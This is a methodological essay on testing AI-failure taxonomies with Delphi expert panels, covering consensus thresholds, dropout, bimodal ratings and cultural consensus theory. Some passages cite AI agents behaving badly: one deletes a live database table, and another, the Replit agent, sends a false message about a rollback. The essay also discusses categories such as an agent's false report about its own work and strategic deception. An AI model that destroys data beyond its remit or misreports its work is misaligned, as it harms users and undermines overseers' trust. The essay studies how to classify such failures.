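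Seeing the group's average can still sway panellists. In an experiment described by Schifano and Niederberger, panellists were more likely to shift towards the group when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. They also warn that some experts may go along with the majority just to end the survey. Summarising the comments also takes care, and 62% of the studies in their review did not report how the researchers had analysed the open answers.

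The panel then rates the items again, including any the team reworded. If a rewording changed the meaning, Gattrell and colleagues treated the result as a new item. By the same rule, merging two categories creates a new one, and the panel's earlier ratings of the original two don't carry over.

A panel can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when its answers stabilize. Gattrell and colleagues planned three rounds and required an item to reach the 80% threshold in at least two of them. The item on reporting the role of patients and the public received 87.5% support in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third. Niederberger and colleagues accepted an item as soon as it passed and did not ask about it again. Under that procedure, the patient item would have entered the checklist after the first round, and nobody would have learned that support for it was unstable.

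The final report should let readers retrace the panel's process. ACCORD and DELPHISTAR both call for the number of experts in each round, the definition of consensus, the form of the feedback and the results. ACCORD also covers items the researchers changed or removed, conflicts of interest, and any part the steering committee played in the panel's decisions. CREDES, an earlier guideline from palliative care, recommends reporting each round separately to show how agreement developed. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends DELPHISTAR for the health and social sciences, with ACCORD or CREDES as alternatives. None of the three was written with AI in mind, but their main items apply to any panel. A team testing a taxonomy should also publish the exact version the panel saw in each round, because the published taxonomy may differ from all of them.

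### Questions that test the categories

The questionnaire needs separate questions about whether the failure belongs in the taxonomy, whether the definition is clear, whether the name is misleading, and whether another category already covers it. An expert who answers no to "Do you agree with this category?" could be objecting on any of these grounds, and each calls for a different repair.

| Question for the panel | What to do if many experts object |
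|---|---|
| Does this failure belong in a taxonomy with this scope? | Remove the category or restate the scope |
| Could you tell from the definition whether a case belongs here? | Rewrite the definition and ask again |
| Does any case fit both this category and another? Describe it. | Merge the two or add a rule for choosing between them |
| Does the category combine failures that people should record separately? | Split it and have the panel rate the parts |
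| Which failures have you seen, or do you expect, that fit nowhere? | Find a place for them or add a category |

A panel might rate "false report by an agent about its own work" high for relevance and low for clarity. This would mean the experts agree that such failures matter but think the definition can't yet identify them. A single average of the two ratings would hide this. Panellists' examples are also more useful than their ratings, because if three panellists independently describe the same borderline case, the team can write a rule for it and show them the rule in the next round.

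Panelists cannot answer any of these questions by rating severity. Severity ratings help people decide what to work on first, which was the aim when 272 experts rated the MIT subdomains, but the raters take the categories as given. *Psychopathia Machinalis*, for example, has a category for an AI that discards human constraints as obsolete. An expert could give this category the highest severity score and still think that it combines several different failures, or that nobody could recognise a case of it. The same expert may see badly formatted input as a minor problem, yet it makes an excellent category because anyone can tell whether a case belongs in it. High severity ratings throughout a taxonomy therefore don't show that its categories are well defined.

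### When a panel counts as agreeing

Schifano and Niederberger found that 81% of the studies in their review defined consensus as a percentage of panellists who agree. *How to improve patient safety in fragile, conflict-affected and vulnerable settings*, a plan for a Delphi study, sets the threshold at more than 70%, Niederberger and colleagues at 75% or more, and Gattrell and colleagues at 80% or more. The 70% rule also applies to disagreement, so a panel can reach consensus that a statement is wrong. This is worth copying for a taxonomy, because a rule that recognises only agreement gives "no consensus" both when most experts reject a category and when they are split.

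Other rules measure how far apart the ratings are. Suppose 20 experts rate a category's relevance from 1 to 5. Seven give it a 5, eight a 4, three a 3 and two a 2. Fifteen of the 20, or 75%, rated it 4 or 5. The median, which is the middle value when the ratings are put in order, is 4.

The interquartile range is the distance between the point that cuts off the lowest quarter of the ratings and the point that cuts off the highest quarter. Here the fifth and sixth lowest ratings are 3 and 4, so the lower point is 3.5. The upper point is 5, and the range is 1.5. (Statistical packages calculate quartiles in slightly different ways, and the common methods give between 1.25 and 2 for these ratings.)

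| Rule for consensus | Result for this category | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70% rate it 4 or 5 | 75% | Passes |
| At least 75% rate it 4 or 5 | 75% | Passes |
| At least 80% rate it 4 or 5 | 75% | Fails |
| Interquartile range is at most 1 | 1.5 | Fails |
| At least 90% are within one point of the median, and over 60% are on it | 90% and 40% | Fails |

The experts' ratings are the same in every row. A percentage rule counts supporters and ignores how strongly the others object, so the result would be the same if all five dissenters had chosen 1. The interquartile range measures how spread out the ratings are, not whether they are high or low. If twenty experts all rated the category 2, the range would be zero, even though they agreed that the category should be removed. A team that uses the range therefore needs a second rule for how high the ratings must be.

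The rule in the last row is the strictest, and this category fails it. Eighteen of the 20 ratings lie within one point of the median, which just satisfies the first half of the rule. The category fails the second half because only eight people chose exactly 4. The seven who chose 5 count against consensus, even though they rated the category higher. This rule may suit a panel that has to agree on a number, but it makes little sense if the panel is only deciding whether to keep a category.

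The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed another measure, the *content validity ratio*, in 1975 for choosing the items in a test. Each expert calls an item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If *n*ₑ of *N* experts call it essential, the ratio is

(*n*ₑ − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. If 15 of 20 experts call it essential, the ratio is (15 − 10)/10 = 0.5. The ratio is the percentage of experts who call the item essential, put on a different scale, so 75% always gives 0.5 and 80% always gives 0.6.

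Lawshe's measure differs in that it counts how many panelists consider a category "essential", which a relevance rating of 4 or 5 doesn't necessarily imply. If all 15 supporters of the category above also thought it essential, the ratio would be 0.5. If only the seven who gave it a 5 did, the ratio would be (7 − 10)/10 = −0.3, and the category would fail badly. A taxonomy can reasonably include categories that are useful but not essential, so the ratio is better for identifying a core list than for deciding what to remove.

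Researchers often compare the ratio with what chance would produce. If 20 experts voted by tossing coins, 15 or more would say "essential" about 2% of the time, and 14 or more about 6% of the time. A panel of 20 therefore needs 15 such votes to pass the usual 5% test, while a panel of five has to be unanimous. Passing shows only that the experts were not voting at random, which most people would have assumed anyway.

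### The patient-safety survey

In the early 2000s, hospitals in different countries recorded things going wrong under different schemes and could not combine their data, a problem that people who classify AI failures will recognise. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) mentions a survey that found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event". The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a group to draft a common classification from existing schemes. The group then put the draft to experts in a two-round Delphi survey on the web.

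*Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Thomson, Lewalle and colleagues, 2009) describes the survey, which was meant to test whether the draft was relevant and acceptable and to refine it before field testing. The first round drew 253 responses from specialists in patient safety, reporting systems, classification theory, law, medicine, consumer advocacy and other fields. Only 30% of them, about 76 people, answered the second round.

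In the first round, 14% of respondents felt that the framework was missing at least one class. When Thomson and colleagues read the comments, they found that most of these respondents were asking for concepts to be added within the existing classes. The framework has two levels, with broad classes such as "contributing factors/hazards" and narrower concepts such as "fatigue/exhaustion" within them. Someone who did not find fatigue among the classes might well have reported a missing class. If the drafting group had relied on the percentage alone, it would have added classes that nobody needed. A panel on AI failures could easily make the same mistake with another two-level taxonomy, such as the one by Li and colleagues.

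Respondents also wanted the group to clarify the classification's purpose, structure and depth. The group revised the draft, and the second-round results were more positive, but respondents still had concerns about the terminology and how the classes related to one another. In response, the group made further significant changes to the framework and its major classes. The survey had no third round, so respondents never rated the final framework.

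Other experts examined it at a WHO "challenge group" meeting in April 2008, and French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean speakers checked whether the concepts worked in their languages. Runciman and colleagues report that the drafting group settled the definitions by email and at five meetings, using sources that included over 700 Delphi responses. The group arrived at 46 key concepts and added two more in response to the challenge group's comments. The Delphi respondents offered comments and suggestions, but they did not approve the final definitions by vote.

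The finished framework had ten classes, including incident type, patient outcomes, contributing factors and detection. Sherman, Castro and colleagues report in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* that it had around 600 concepts, of which only the key ones were fully defined. They list the remaining work as defining the rest, writing guidance for users, and testing the classification in the real world to see whether it was fit for purpose. They also disclose that some members of the drafting group had ties to the older schemes on which the group had based the new one.

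WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) states that the Delphi survey and the experts' analysis "evaluated" the framework's validity, and that the technical experts found it fit for purpose. It also states that the framework is "not yet a complete classification". Both statements can be true if "validity" means that experts found the broad structure relevant and acceptable, which is what Thomson and colleagues set out to test. A hospital manager who read only the first statement could easily think that "validity" meant more than this.

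A survey of this kind can't show whether people will apply a taxonomy consistently, as an example from the same document illustrates. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin gets up at night, slips and falls. If there is no harm, the incident type is "patient accident - fall". If staff find the patient unrousable on the floor the next morning, the type is likely to be "clinical management", and the fall becomes a contributing factor. The classification of the fall depends on the harm that followed, and local rules decide which type is the principal one. Two hospitals could therefore record identical falls differently, even if experts find the scheme sensible. To find out whether that happens, people have to classify real cases.

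Mitchell and Faris (2018), in *Operationalising the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety*, adapted the framework to record healthcare-related deaths in Australia. They cut the ten top-level categories to nine and reviewed the sub-categories for incident types and contributing factors "to try to ensure mutual exclusivity". The survey had therefore not produced categories they could use unchanged. This doesn't prove that the original was faulty, because WHO had deliberately allowed one incident to have several types. For example, if someone sets up an infusion pump wrongly and it delivers an overdose, that counts as both a medication incident and an equipment incident.

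*Developing a patient safety incident classification system for primary care* (Klemp, Dovey and colleagues, 2015) reports a smaller Delphi study whose questions were closer to those in the table above. The researchers first reviewed 20 existing classification systems and found that only nine defined or described their categories, only eight had been tested for reliability, and only three came with instructions. They then drafted their own system for general practice and asked experts whether its dimensions, classes and sub-classes were relevant and adequate and whether its definitions were appropriate.

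Thirty-six experts from 16 countries answered the second round. More than 90% thought that the five dimensions, such as the type of incident and its causes, were sufficient. Fewer, though still "more than two-thirds", thought the classes within each dimension were sufficient. This gap is probably typical, because it is easier to agree that incidents have types and causes than to agree on what the types are. For AI failures, too, a panel's approval of the top-level headings is weak evidence that the modes beneath them are right. Klemp and colleagues add that nobody had yet evaluated or pre-tested the system, so they could give no information on its feasibility or validity.

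### Choices that change the result

The ACCORD and DELPHISTAR panels answered nearly the same question, within a few years of each other, about what researchers should report in a consensus study. The ACCORD checklist includes how researchers piloted their materials and whether they kept panellists anonymous. The DELPHISTAR panel rejected both items, with 42% support for reporting a pretest of the questionnaire and 49% for reporting how researchers handled anonymity.

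For the DELPHISTAR panel, Niederberger and colleagues recruited people who had published at least five Delphi studies or had written about the method. For the ACCORD panel, Gattrell and colleagues also recruited patients, journal editors, policymakers and people who work in medical publishing. The ACCORD panel used a five-point scale and an 80% threshold, while the DELPHISTAR panel used a seven-point scale and a 75% threshold, so the difference between the checklists can't all be attributed to who was on the panels. Still, a reader who had seen only one of the checklists might have taken it for the view of experts in general.

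A panel of people who have published on AI failures may well judge a taxonomy complete because its members read the same papers as the person who wrote it. Inviting such people is the obvious way to recruit, and Klemp and colleagues did so for their own subject, but Li and colleagues found that papers and bug reports emphasise different failures. Schifano and Niederberger note that mixed panels generally reach consensus on fewer points than uniform ones, so a high rate of agreement may be due as much to recruitment as to the categories.

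Even on a mixed panel, one group can outvote the others if it is much larger. Suppose 30 researchers and ten engineers vote on a category. All the researchers approve it, and all the engineers say they could never apply it to a bug report. The category passes with 75% approval, and only a breakdown by group would show that the engineers, who are supposed to use it, can't. Schifano and Niederberger cite advice to analyse groups separately if each has 15 to 20 members, which is a good reason to recruit more engineers at the start.

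Dropout can create consensus without changing anyone's mind. Take the category that 75% of 20 experts rated 4 or 5. If the two experts who rated it 2 don't return for the second round and everyone else repeats their rating, support rises to 15 of 18, or 83%, and the interquartile range falls from 1.5 to 1. The category now passes both the 80% rule and the interquartile rule, after failing both in the first round. Experts who think a taxonomy is misconceived have the least reason to fill in a second long questionnaire about it.

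In the patient-safety survey, 70% of the first-round respondents did not answer the second round. The second round's more positive results might reflect the improved draft, the loss of its critics, or both. A team can check by comparing the first-round ratings of those who stayed with the ratings of those who left. If those who left were noticeably more critical, the team should say so when it reports the later results.

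Gattrell and colleagues lost few panellists after voting began, with 58, 54 and 51 completing the three rounds. Niederberger and colleagues' emails reached 934 experts, but most dropped out before the start, and only 91 completed the first round and 56 the third. The median number of Delphi studies that panellists had worked on rose from six to nine between the first and second rounds, so less experienced panellists were probably more likely to leave.

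A fixed list also limits what a panel can find. The WHO group started from classifications used in developed countries, although it intended the result for developing countries too. Respondents could object to what was in the draft and name omissions, but someone who has just read a list of categories is likely to think in terms of those categories. An open first round avoids this, but the answers vary in wording and level of detail, and the researchers must decide which ones mean the same thing. Those decisions can reintroduce the framework that the researchers wanted to withhold from the panel, so it is better if someone who did not write the taxonomy sorts the answers.

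Authors can also shape the list before the panel sees it. The ACCORD steering committee first voted on 56 candidate items and excluded some. It then sent the panel the excluded items with the survey materials so that panellists could object. A team that trims its taxonomy before a Delphi should do the same, because experts can't defend a category they don't know about.

The threshold is the easiest part to choose to suit a desired result, because a team that has seen the ratings knows which categories each rule would keep. The category in the worked example passes at "at least 75%" and fails at "more than 75%". If the team treats the three people who chose 3 as abstaining, support rises to 15 of 17, or 88%. Gattrell and colleagues ruled this out by stating in advance that neutral votes would count in the total.

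The length of the rating scale also affects how much consensus a panel appears to reach. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of three-point, five-point and nine-point scales, all with a 75% cut-off. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the researchers counted a different number of points as agreement on each scale. "75% agreed" therefore means little unless researchers report the scale and which answers counted as agreement.

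Even a threshold fixed in advance can accept one item and exclude another with almost the same support. In the DELPHISTAR study, the panel accepted an item on illustrating the Delphi process, for example with a flow chart, with 42 of 56 votes, exactly 75%. An item on the external validity of the findings received 39 votes, 74% of those who rated it, and missed the threshold by one vote. Little was lost, because the panel had already accepted a broader item on validity. But the different outcomes don't show that the experts valued flow charts and didn't care about external validity. Niederberger and colleagues suggest that future versions might list such near misses as "desirable", and a taxonomy could likewise mark categories that narrowly failed.

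A committee sometimes has good reason to overrule its panel. The ACCORD panel failed to agree on the item on patients and the public, but its comments showed that many objections were about terminology, or about patients being relevant to only some studies. All 11 committee members voted to restore the item. The committee published the three percentages, the panel's comments and its own reasons, so a reader who disagrees with the decision can remove the item.

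## Working out why experts disagree

The committee could not have learned from the ACCORD panel's votes why panellists objected to the item on patients. A vote that misses the threshold shows only that experts disagree, and the next step depends on the reason. Rewording a definition helps when experts read it differently, but when they expect different behaviour from AI systems, they need evidence instead.

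### Words, facts, values and boundaries

Experts can disagree because they use a word differently. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts rated 24 risks, including "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Some panellists objected that AI has no goals of its own. Another gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a live database while working through a checklist it wrote for itself. He counted each item on the checklist as a goal of the AI, wherever the item came from. The two sides may agree about everything the agent did and disagree only about what to call a goal.

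Small changes in a question can have the same effect. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. If you ask people how confident they are that a star *will* come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, but so is 4/6 if you ask whether a star *could* come up. Experts who rate whether an agent "may deceive its user" can give different ratings in the same way without disagreeing about agents.

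Two panellists disagreed about facts, and later events will show whose forecast was closer. One extrapolated from recent trends that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete software tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought this made catastrophic misalignment quite likely. The other expected many narrow systems that would each cause less damage.

Experts sometimes disagree because their values differ. In a dispute about who should answer for discriminatory outputs, one panellist compared AI to a knife. He argued that if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will sell blunt knives, so users should carry more of the responsibility. Others wanted to hold the companies that build the models responsible. The panellists could agree on exactly how the bias arose and still disagree about who should answer for it.

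Experts can disagree because they draw the boundaries between categories differently. One panellist described multi-agent risks as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right. Another gave "lack of transparency" a low chance of causing harm because he thought its bad effects belonged under other headings. His rating went into the same average as those of people who thought the danger itself was small.

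| Experts disagree about | Question to ask them | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Can you describe the failure without using the disputed word? | Rewrite the definition and have them rate it again |
| Facts | What would you have to observe to change your rating? | Look for that evidence, or record both predictions until it exists |
| Values | If you agreed on all the facts, would you still disagree? | Publish the competing standards and state which one the taxonomy uses |
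| Boundaries | Which cases would you move, and to which category? | Merge or split the categories, or record the disputed feature separately |

One argument can involve all of these. Suppose two experts disagree about whether the Replit agent's false message about the rollback was deception. They may define deception differently, or they may disagree about whether the agent had the right information. One may think it worse to miss a deceptive system than to accuse an honest one, and so want a lower standard of proof. Or they may agree on all of this but disagree about whether deception should be a separate category from other false reports. It makes sense to settle the definition first, because people who mean different things by "deception" can't usefully compare evidence about it.

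### How a median hides a split

Suppose 20 experts rate the relevance of "false report by an agent about its own work" from 1 to 5. Nine choose 2, two choose 3 and nine choose 5. The median is 3, so a report might describe the category as "moderately relevant", even though only two experts rated it that way.

The interquartile range is 3, a warning that the ratings are far apart. But a panel with scattered opinions can produce the same two numbers:

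| | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split panel | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Scattered panel | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

If a panel's ratings are scattered, the experts may not have understood the question. When the ratings instead split into two groups, each group has a definite opinion, and the team should find out what those opinions are. A bar chart of the ratings makes the difference easy to see.

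A large study produces more charts than most people will look at. Saeri and colleagues asked about so many combinations of risk, actor and industry that they would need 672. Statisticians sometimes use the *bimodality coefficient* to pick out distributions with two peaks:

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

Skewness measures how lopsided the ratings are, and kurtosis measures how much of their spread comes from extreme values. The coefficient is 0.92 for the split panel and 0.62 for the scattered one. A panel spread evenly over the five points would get 0.59. But if 19 experts choose 4 and one chooses 1, the coefficient reaches its maximum of 1, although the panel has one dissenter and no second camp. The coefficient can help in choosing which charts to look at first, but it shouldn't decide anything. A cruder rule, which avoids this problem, flags an item if at least a third of the panel chose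 each of two ratings and fewer people chose any rating between them.

After finding two peaks, the team can check whether the camps differ in background, for example whether engineers chose 2 and researchers chose 5. It should decide beforehand which backgrounds to compare, because comparing many can turn up a difference by chance. For example, the team might compare the nine people who chose 2 with the nine who chose 5 on 20 characteristics, each shared by half of the 18 people. Even if none of the characteristics matters, it should expect about one to split seven to two or more unevenly between the camps.

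Small groups limit these comparisons even when the panel is large. Only nine of the 272 experts gave a frontier AI company as their employer, and 12 worked for governments. Each expert rated only some of the risks, so a given risk may have just two or three ratings from AI company employees. This matters because the panel was judging how responsible those companies are.

The last check is whether the split persists from one round to the next. If it disappears once the experts have read one another's reasons, it was probably a misunderstanding, though some people may have given in to the majority. If it persists, the experts probably disagree about something more fundamental. The team has to compare each person's answers between rounds, not just the totals. If five experts move from 2 to 5 and five others move from 5 to 2, the bar chart stays the same even though half the panel has changed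 its mind.

Even a stable answer may not reflect careful thought. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's earlier ratings to save them work, so an expert who carefully reconsidered a rating and kept it would look the same as one who clicked past it. Written comments can help distinguish the two. One panellist explained why he had raised his rating of schools' vulnerability from "minimally" to "highly". Another kept governments and regulators at "minimally responsible" and argued that the majority had made a category error.

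### Testing for a shared answer key

*Cultural consensus theory* helps to show whether experts who split on many questions divide along the same lines each time or along different ones. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced it in anthropology in 1986 to work out what members of a culture believe when the researcher doesn't know the answers. They tested whether people's answers fit a single shared answer key that some people know better than others.

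Suppose experts answer 200 questions of the form "Does this case belong in this category?" with yes or no. In the simplest version of the model, expert *i* knows the key's answer to a proportion *D*ᵢ of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. This proportion is the expert's *competence*. Two experts give the same answer whenever both know it, and half the time otherwise. If *m*ᵢⱼ is the proportion of questions on which experts *i* and *j* match, then

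*m*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/2, so *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = 2*m*ᵢⱼ − 1.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 86% of the questions, Ann and Carl on 72.5%, and Ben and Carl on 70%. These rates alone give the product of each pair's competences, which is 0.72 for Ann and Ben, 0.45 for Ann and Carl, and 0.40 for Ben and Carl. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ann's competence, 0.81, so hers is 0.9. Ben's is then 0.8 and Carl's is 0.5.

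The model then gives more weight to the answers of more competent people. Including lucky guesses, Ann matches the key 95% of the time, Ben 90% and Carl 75%. If Ann answers no to a question and the other two answer yes, the probability that the answer in the key is yes is only 59%, even though a simple majority vote would settle the question.

This assumes that there is one answer key. To check, researchers tabulate the agreement between every pair of experts and use factor analysis to find the patterns that best explain it. If there is one key, a single pattern should account for most of the agreement and nobody should have negative competence. A common rule requires the strongest pattern's eigenvalue to be at least three times the second's.

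A panel split into two camps can pass that test. For example, if 20 experts form two camps of ten, and answers correlate at 0.6 within each camp and 0.3 between them, the two largest eigenvalues are 9 and 3, a ratio of exactly three, and every expert has positive competence. The camps share a good deal, but they also differ systematically. Requiring a larger ratio is safer, as is checking the second eigenvector, which shows who belongs to which camp. Newer versions of the model can estimate several answer keys at once.

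The method needs a series of roughly equally difficult questions on one topic, and experts who answer them independently. Ratings from later Delphi rounds aren't independent, because by then the experts have seen one another's answers. Even the first-round data from Saeri and colleagues would be hard to use, because the experts rated only risks they claimed to know about, so many pairs of experts would have rated few of the same risks.

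The term "competence" can also mislead, because in this model it means how closely an expert's answers match the shared key. An expert who is right when everyone else is wrong gets a low score. For a taxonomy, the result shows whether experts use the categories in the same way, but they can all make the same mistake.

### The study of 272 AI experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves or came through professional networks. In total, 214 experts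 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The experts chose to rate the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

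The panelists also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor, such as AI developers and users, are to each risk, and how responsible each is for addressing it. They rated the vulnerability of 14 industries as well. Between rounds, they could read the panel's comments and AI-generated summaries, and see charts of its ratings.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if the world carries on as usual. Five stayed above 10% even if pragmatic efforts are made: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

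Experts disagreed more than the averages suggest. For dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the mean, not the range of expert opinion. If all 120 experts who claimed to know about this risk rated it, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points, which is larger than the mean, so many experts must have given figures far from 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity and report that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe.

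The paper does set a threshold for agreement on vulnerability and responsibility, but describes it in three ways. The chart captions give it as at least 90% of ratings within one point of the median. The methods section adds that more than 60% must equal the median, while the supplement gives that second figure as more than 50%.

The differences affect one of the study's main findings. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most on who is highly vulnerable. Each cell in their results pairs an actor with a risk. Of the cells with a median rating of 5, "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" cells.

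This may be partly arithmetic. Five is the top of the scale, so the median can be 5 only if more than half the ratings are 5. Every cell with a median of 5 therefore meets the supplement's requirement that over 50% of ratings fall on the median, and is already close to 60%. A cell can have a median of 3 with far fewer ratings of 3, as in the split panel, where only two of the 20 experts chose it.

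The requirement about being within one point of the median has the opposite effect. Around a median of 3 it allows ratings of 2, 3 and 4, but around a median of 5 it allows only 4 and 5. Two invented panels of 20 show how the three versions work:

| Version of the rule | Eleven rate 5, eight rate 4, one rates 3 | Five rate 4, nine rate 3, six rate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions: at least 90% within one point of the median | Passes (95%) | Passes (100%) |
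| Supplement: also over 50% on the median | Passes (55%) | Fails (45%) |
| Methods: also over 60% on the median | Fails (55%) | Fails (45%) |

The supplement's version accepts the first panel and rejects the second, although everyone on the second panel is within a point of the median. If Saeri and colleagues used the captions' version to count cells, the gap between 81% and 14% would be strong evidence of real disagreement about the middle cells, because those cells had the easier test. If they required over 50% or 60% on the median, the rule produced some of the gap. Their data are public, so anyone can recalculate both percentages under each version.

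Agreement was also strongest for the most and least vulnerable industries. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for a wider audience, attributes the disagreement about moderately vulnerable industries to uncertainty about how AI adoption will affect them. That may be right, but a median of 3 could also come from two groups of experts who are each quite certain, and the bar charts would show which is the case.

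### Ratings that exposed problems in the taxonomy

Although Saeri and colleagues did not set out to test the MIT categories, some of the experts' answers revealed problems with them.

The clearest was "AI welfare and rights", which concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be sentient. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democracy, but not harm to an AI system. The instructions told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, not a judgement of the risk. The list of actors did not include an AI system that could itself be vulnerable. Experts also disagreed about whether they were assigning responsibility for harm to AI systems or for harm to humans.

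The researchers left AI welfare out of the main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as evidence that it is unimportant. The comments showed that the response scale didn't fit the category. Without them, the ratings would have suggested that experts thought it didn't matter.

Two other categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a weapon, and "dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI system can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The panel gave these risks almost the same probability of catastrophe, 21.0% and 21.5%. Some experts may have had the same disasters in mind for both, so adding the two figures could count those disasters twice.

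The same footnote says that Slattery and colleagues did not treat the categories as mutually exclusive. This is correct, since they state that their domains overlap. But the supplement says the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, and gives this as a reason for choosing it. A reader who saw only the supplement would wrongly conclude that the categories were meant to be mutually exclusive.

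Panellists also commented that some categories were too broad. They noted that "infrastructure provider" included both companies that supply computing power and companies that supply data, which have different responsibilities. One panellist asked for a new category of actor, for people who are refused a loan or a job because of a biased system they never used. The survey already had a category for them, "affected stakeholder". He may have missed it or found the name unhelpful, and a team revising the taxonomy would need to ask him which.

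### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Saeri and colleagues divide their panel's disagreements by type of rating. They consider disagreement about vulnerability largely factual, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They consider disagreement about responsibility largely normative. More data won't settle whether a cloud provider should be held responsible for failures among other companies' agents, because that depends on how much blame you attach to remote causes. They attribute much of the disagreement about severity to the lack of past cases, especially for risks such as misalignment and power centralization.

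This is a useful first sorting, but the comments show that it oversimplifies. One panellist disagreed with the high vulnerability rating for users. He accepted that security attacks would harm users, but thought only developers and companies that deploy AI were "exposed in the relevant sense". He was disputing the meaning of "vulnerable", although the survey had defined it as a combination of exposure and sensitivity to harm.

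Responsibility ratings mix facts and values. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. Obligation is a question of values, but capability and causal influence are mostly questions of fact. Experts gave one rating for all three, so if one rates a cloud provider 2 and another rates it 4, readers can't tell whether they disagree about its obligations or its capabilities. The knife comparison also mixes facts and values. The panellist who made it also claimed that nobody can trace a discriminatory output to a particular choice of training data, a claim researchers could investigate.

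The panellist who kept his low rating for governments and regulators compared them to judges, who are not responsible for the crimes that come before them. In his view, a regulator's job is to make others deal with the risk. Colleagues who rated regulators "primarily responsible" might agree with that description of the job but count it as responsibility.

A team can avoid much of this confusion by asking about each component separately. Saeri and colleagues note this limitation and explain that finer distinctions would have made an already long survey unmanageable. A team could ask the detailed questions only about categories the panel has already disagreed on.

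### Keeping disagreement visible

The organisers of a *policy Delphi*, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, try to bring out the strongest opposing positions on an issue, whereas an ordinary Delphi panel works towards agreement. Panellists rate each option separately for desirability, feasibility and importance, and rate their confidence in the arguments for it. For a taxonomy, the options might be to keep "strategic deception" as a category, replace it with "false statement about the state of the system", or record both. An engineer might consider it desirable to keep "strategic deception" but not feasible, because nobody can label the cases. If she could give only a single low rating, it would look the same as one from a panellist who thinks deception doesn't matter.

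Any panel's results can include a *minority report*, in which dissenters explain in their own words why they reject a category and what they would put in its place. The team publishes this next to the majority's definition, with the number of people on each side. Saeri and colleagues publish three to five comments on each risk, including some sharp dissent. But they chose comments partly because they represented patterns across several experts, so a good argument that only one person made could be left out. They also don't state how many people shared each opinion, so readers can't tell a lone dissenter from a large minority.

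Saeri and colleagues suggest *adversarial collaboration* for disagreements that their Delphi study could not resolve. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes this as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The opponents agree on the test before they know the result, which makes the result harder for the loser to dismiss.

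The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of this on AI risk with 22 participants in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). At the start, the "concerned" group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "sceptical" group, mostly people with a record of accurate forecasts on general topics, put it at 0.12%.

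The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, and concentrated on ones that events would settle by 2030. In the files that accompany the study, the Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a question that isn't a crux. Eve puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but such an attack would leave her estimate at 3%, so the question doesn't help explain why she disagrees with anyone. If the attack would instead raise her estimate to 10%, then to be consistent she would have to lower it to about 1.8% if no attack happened. The answer would move her estimate by 2.1 percentage points on average, which would make it a good question to watch.

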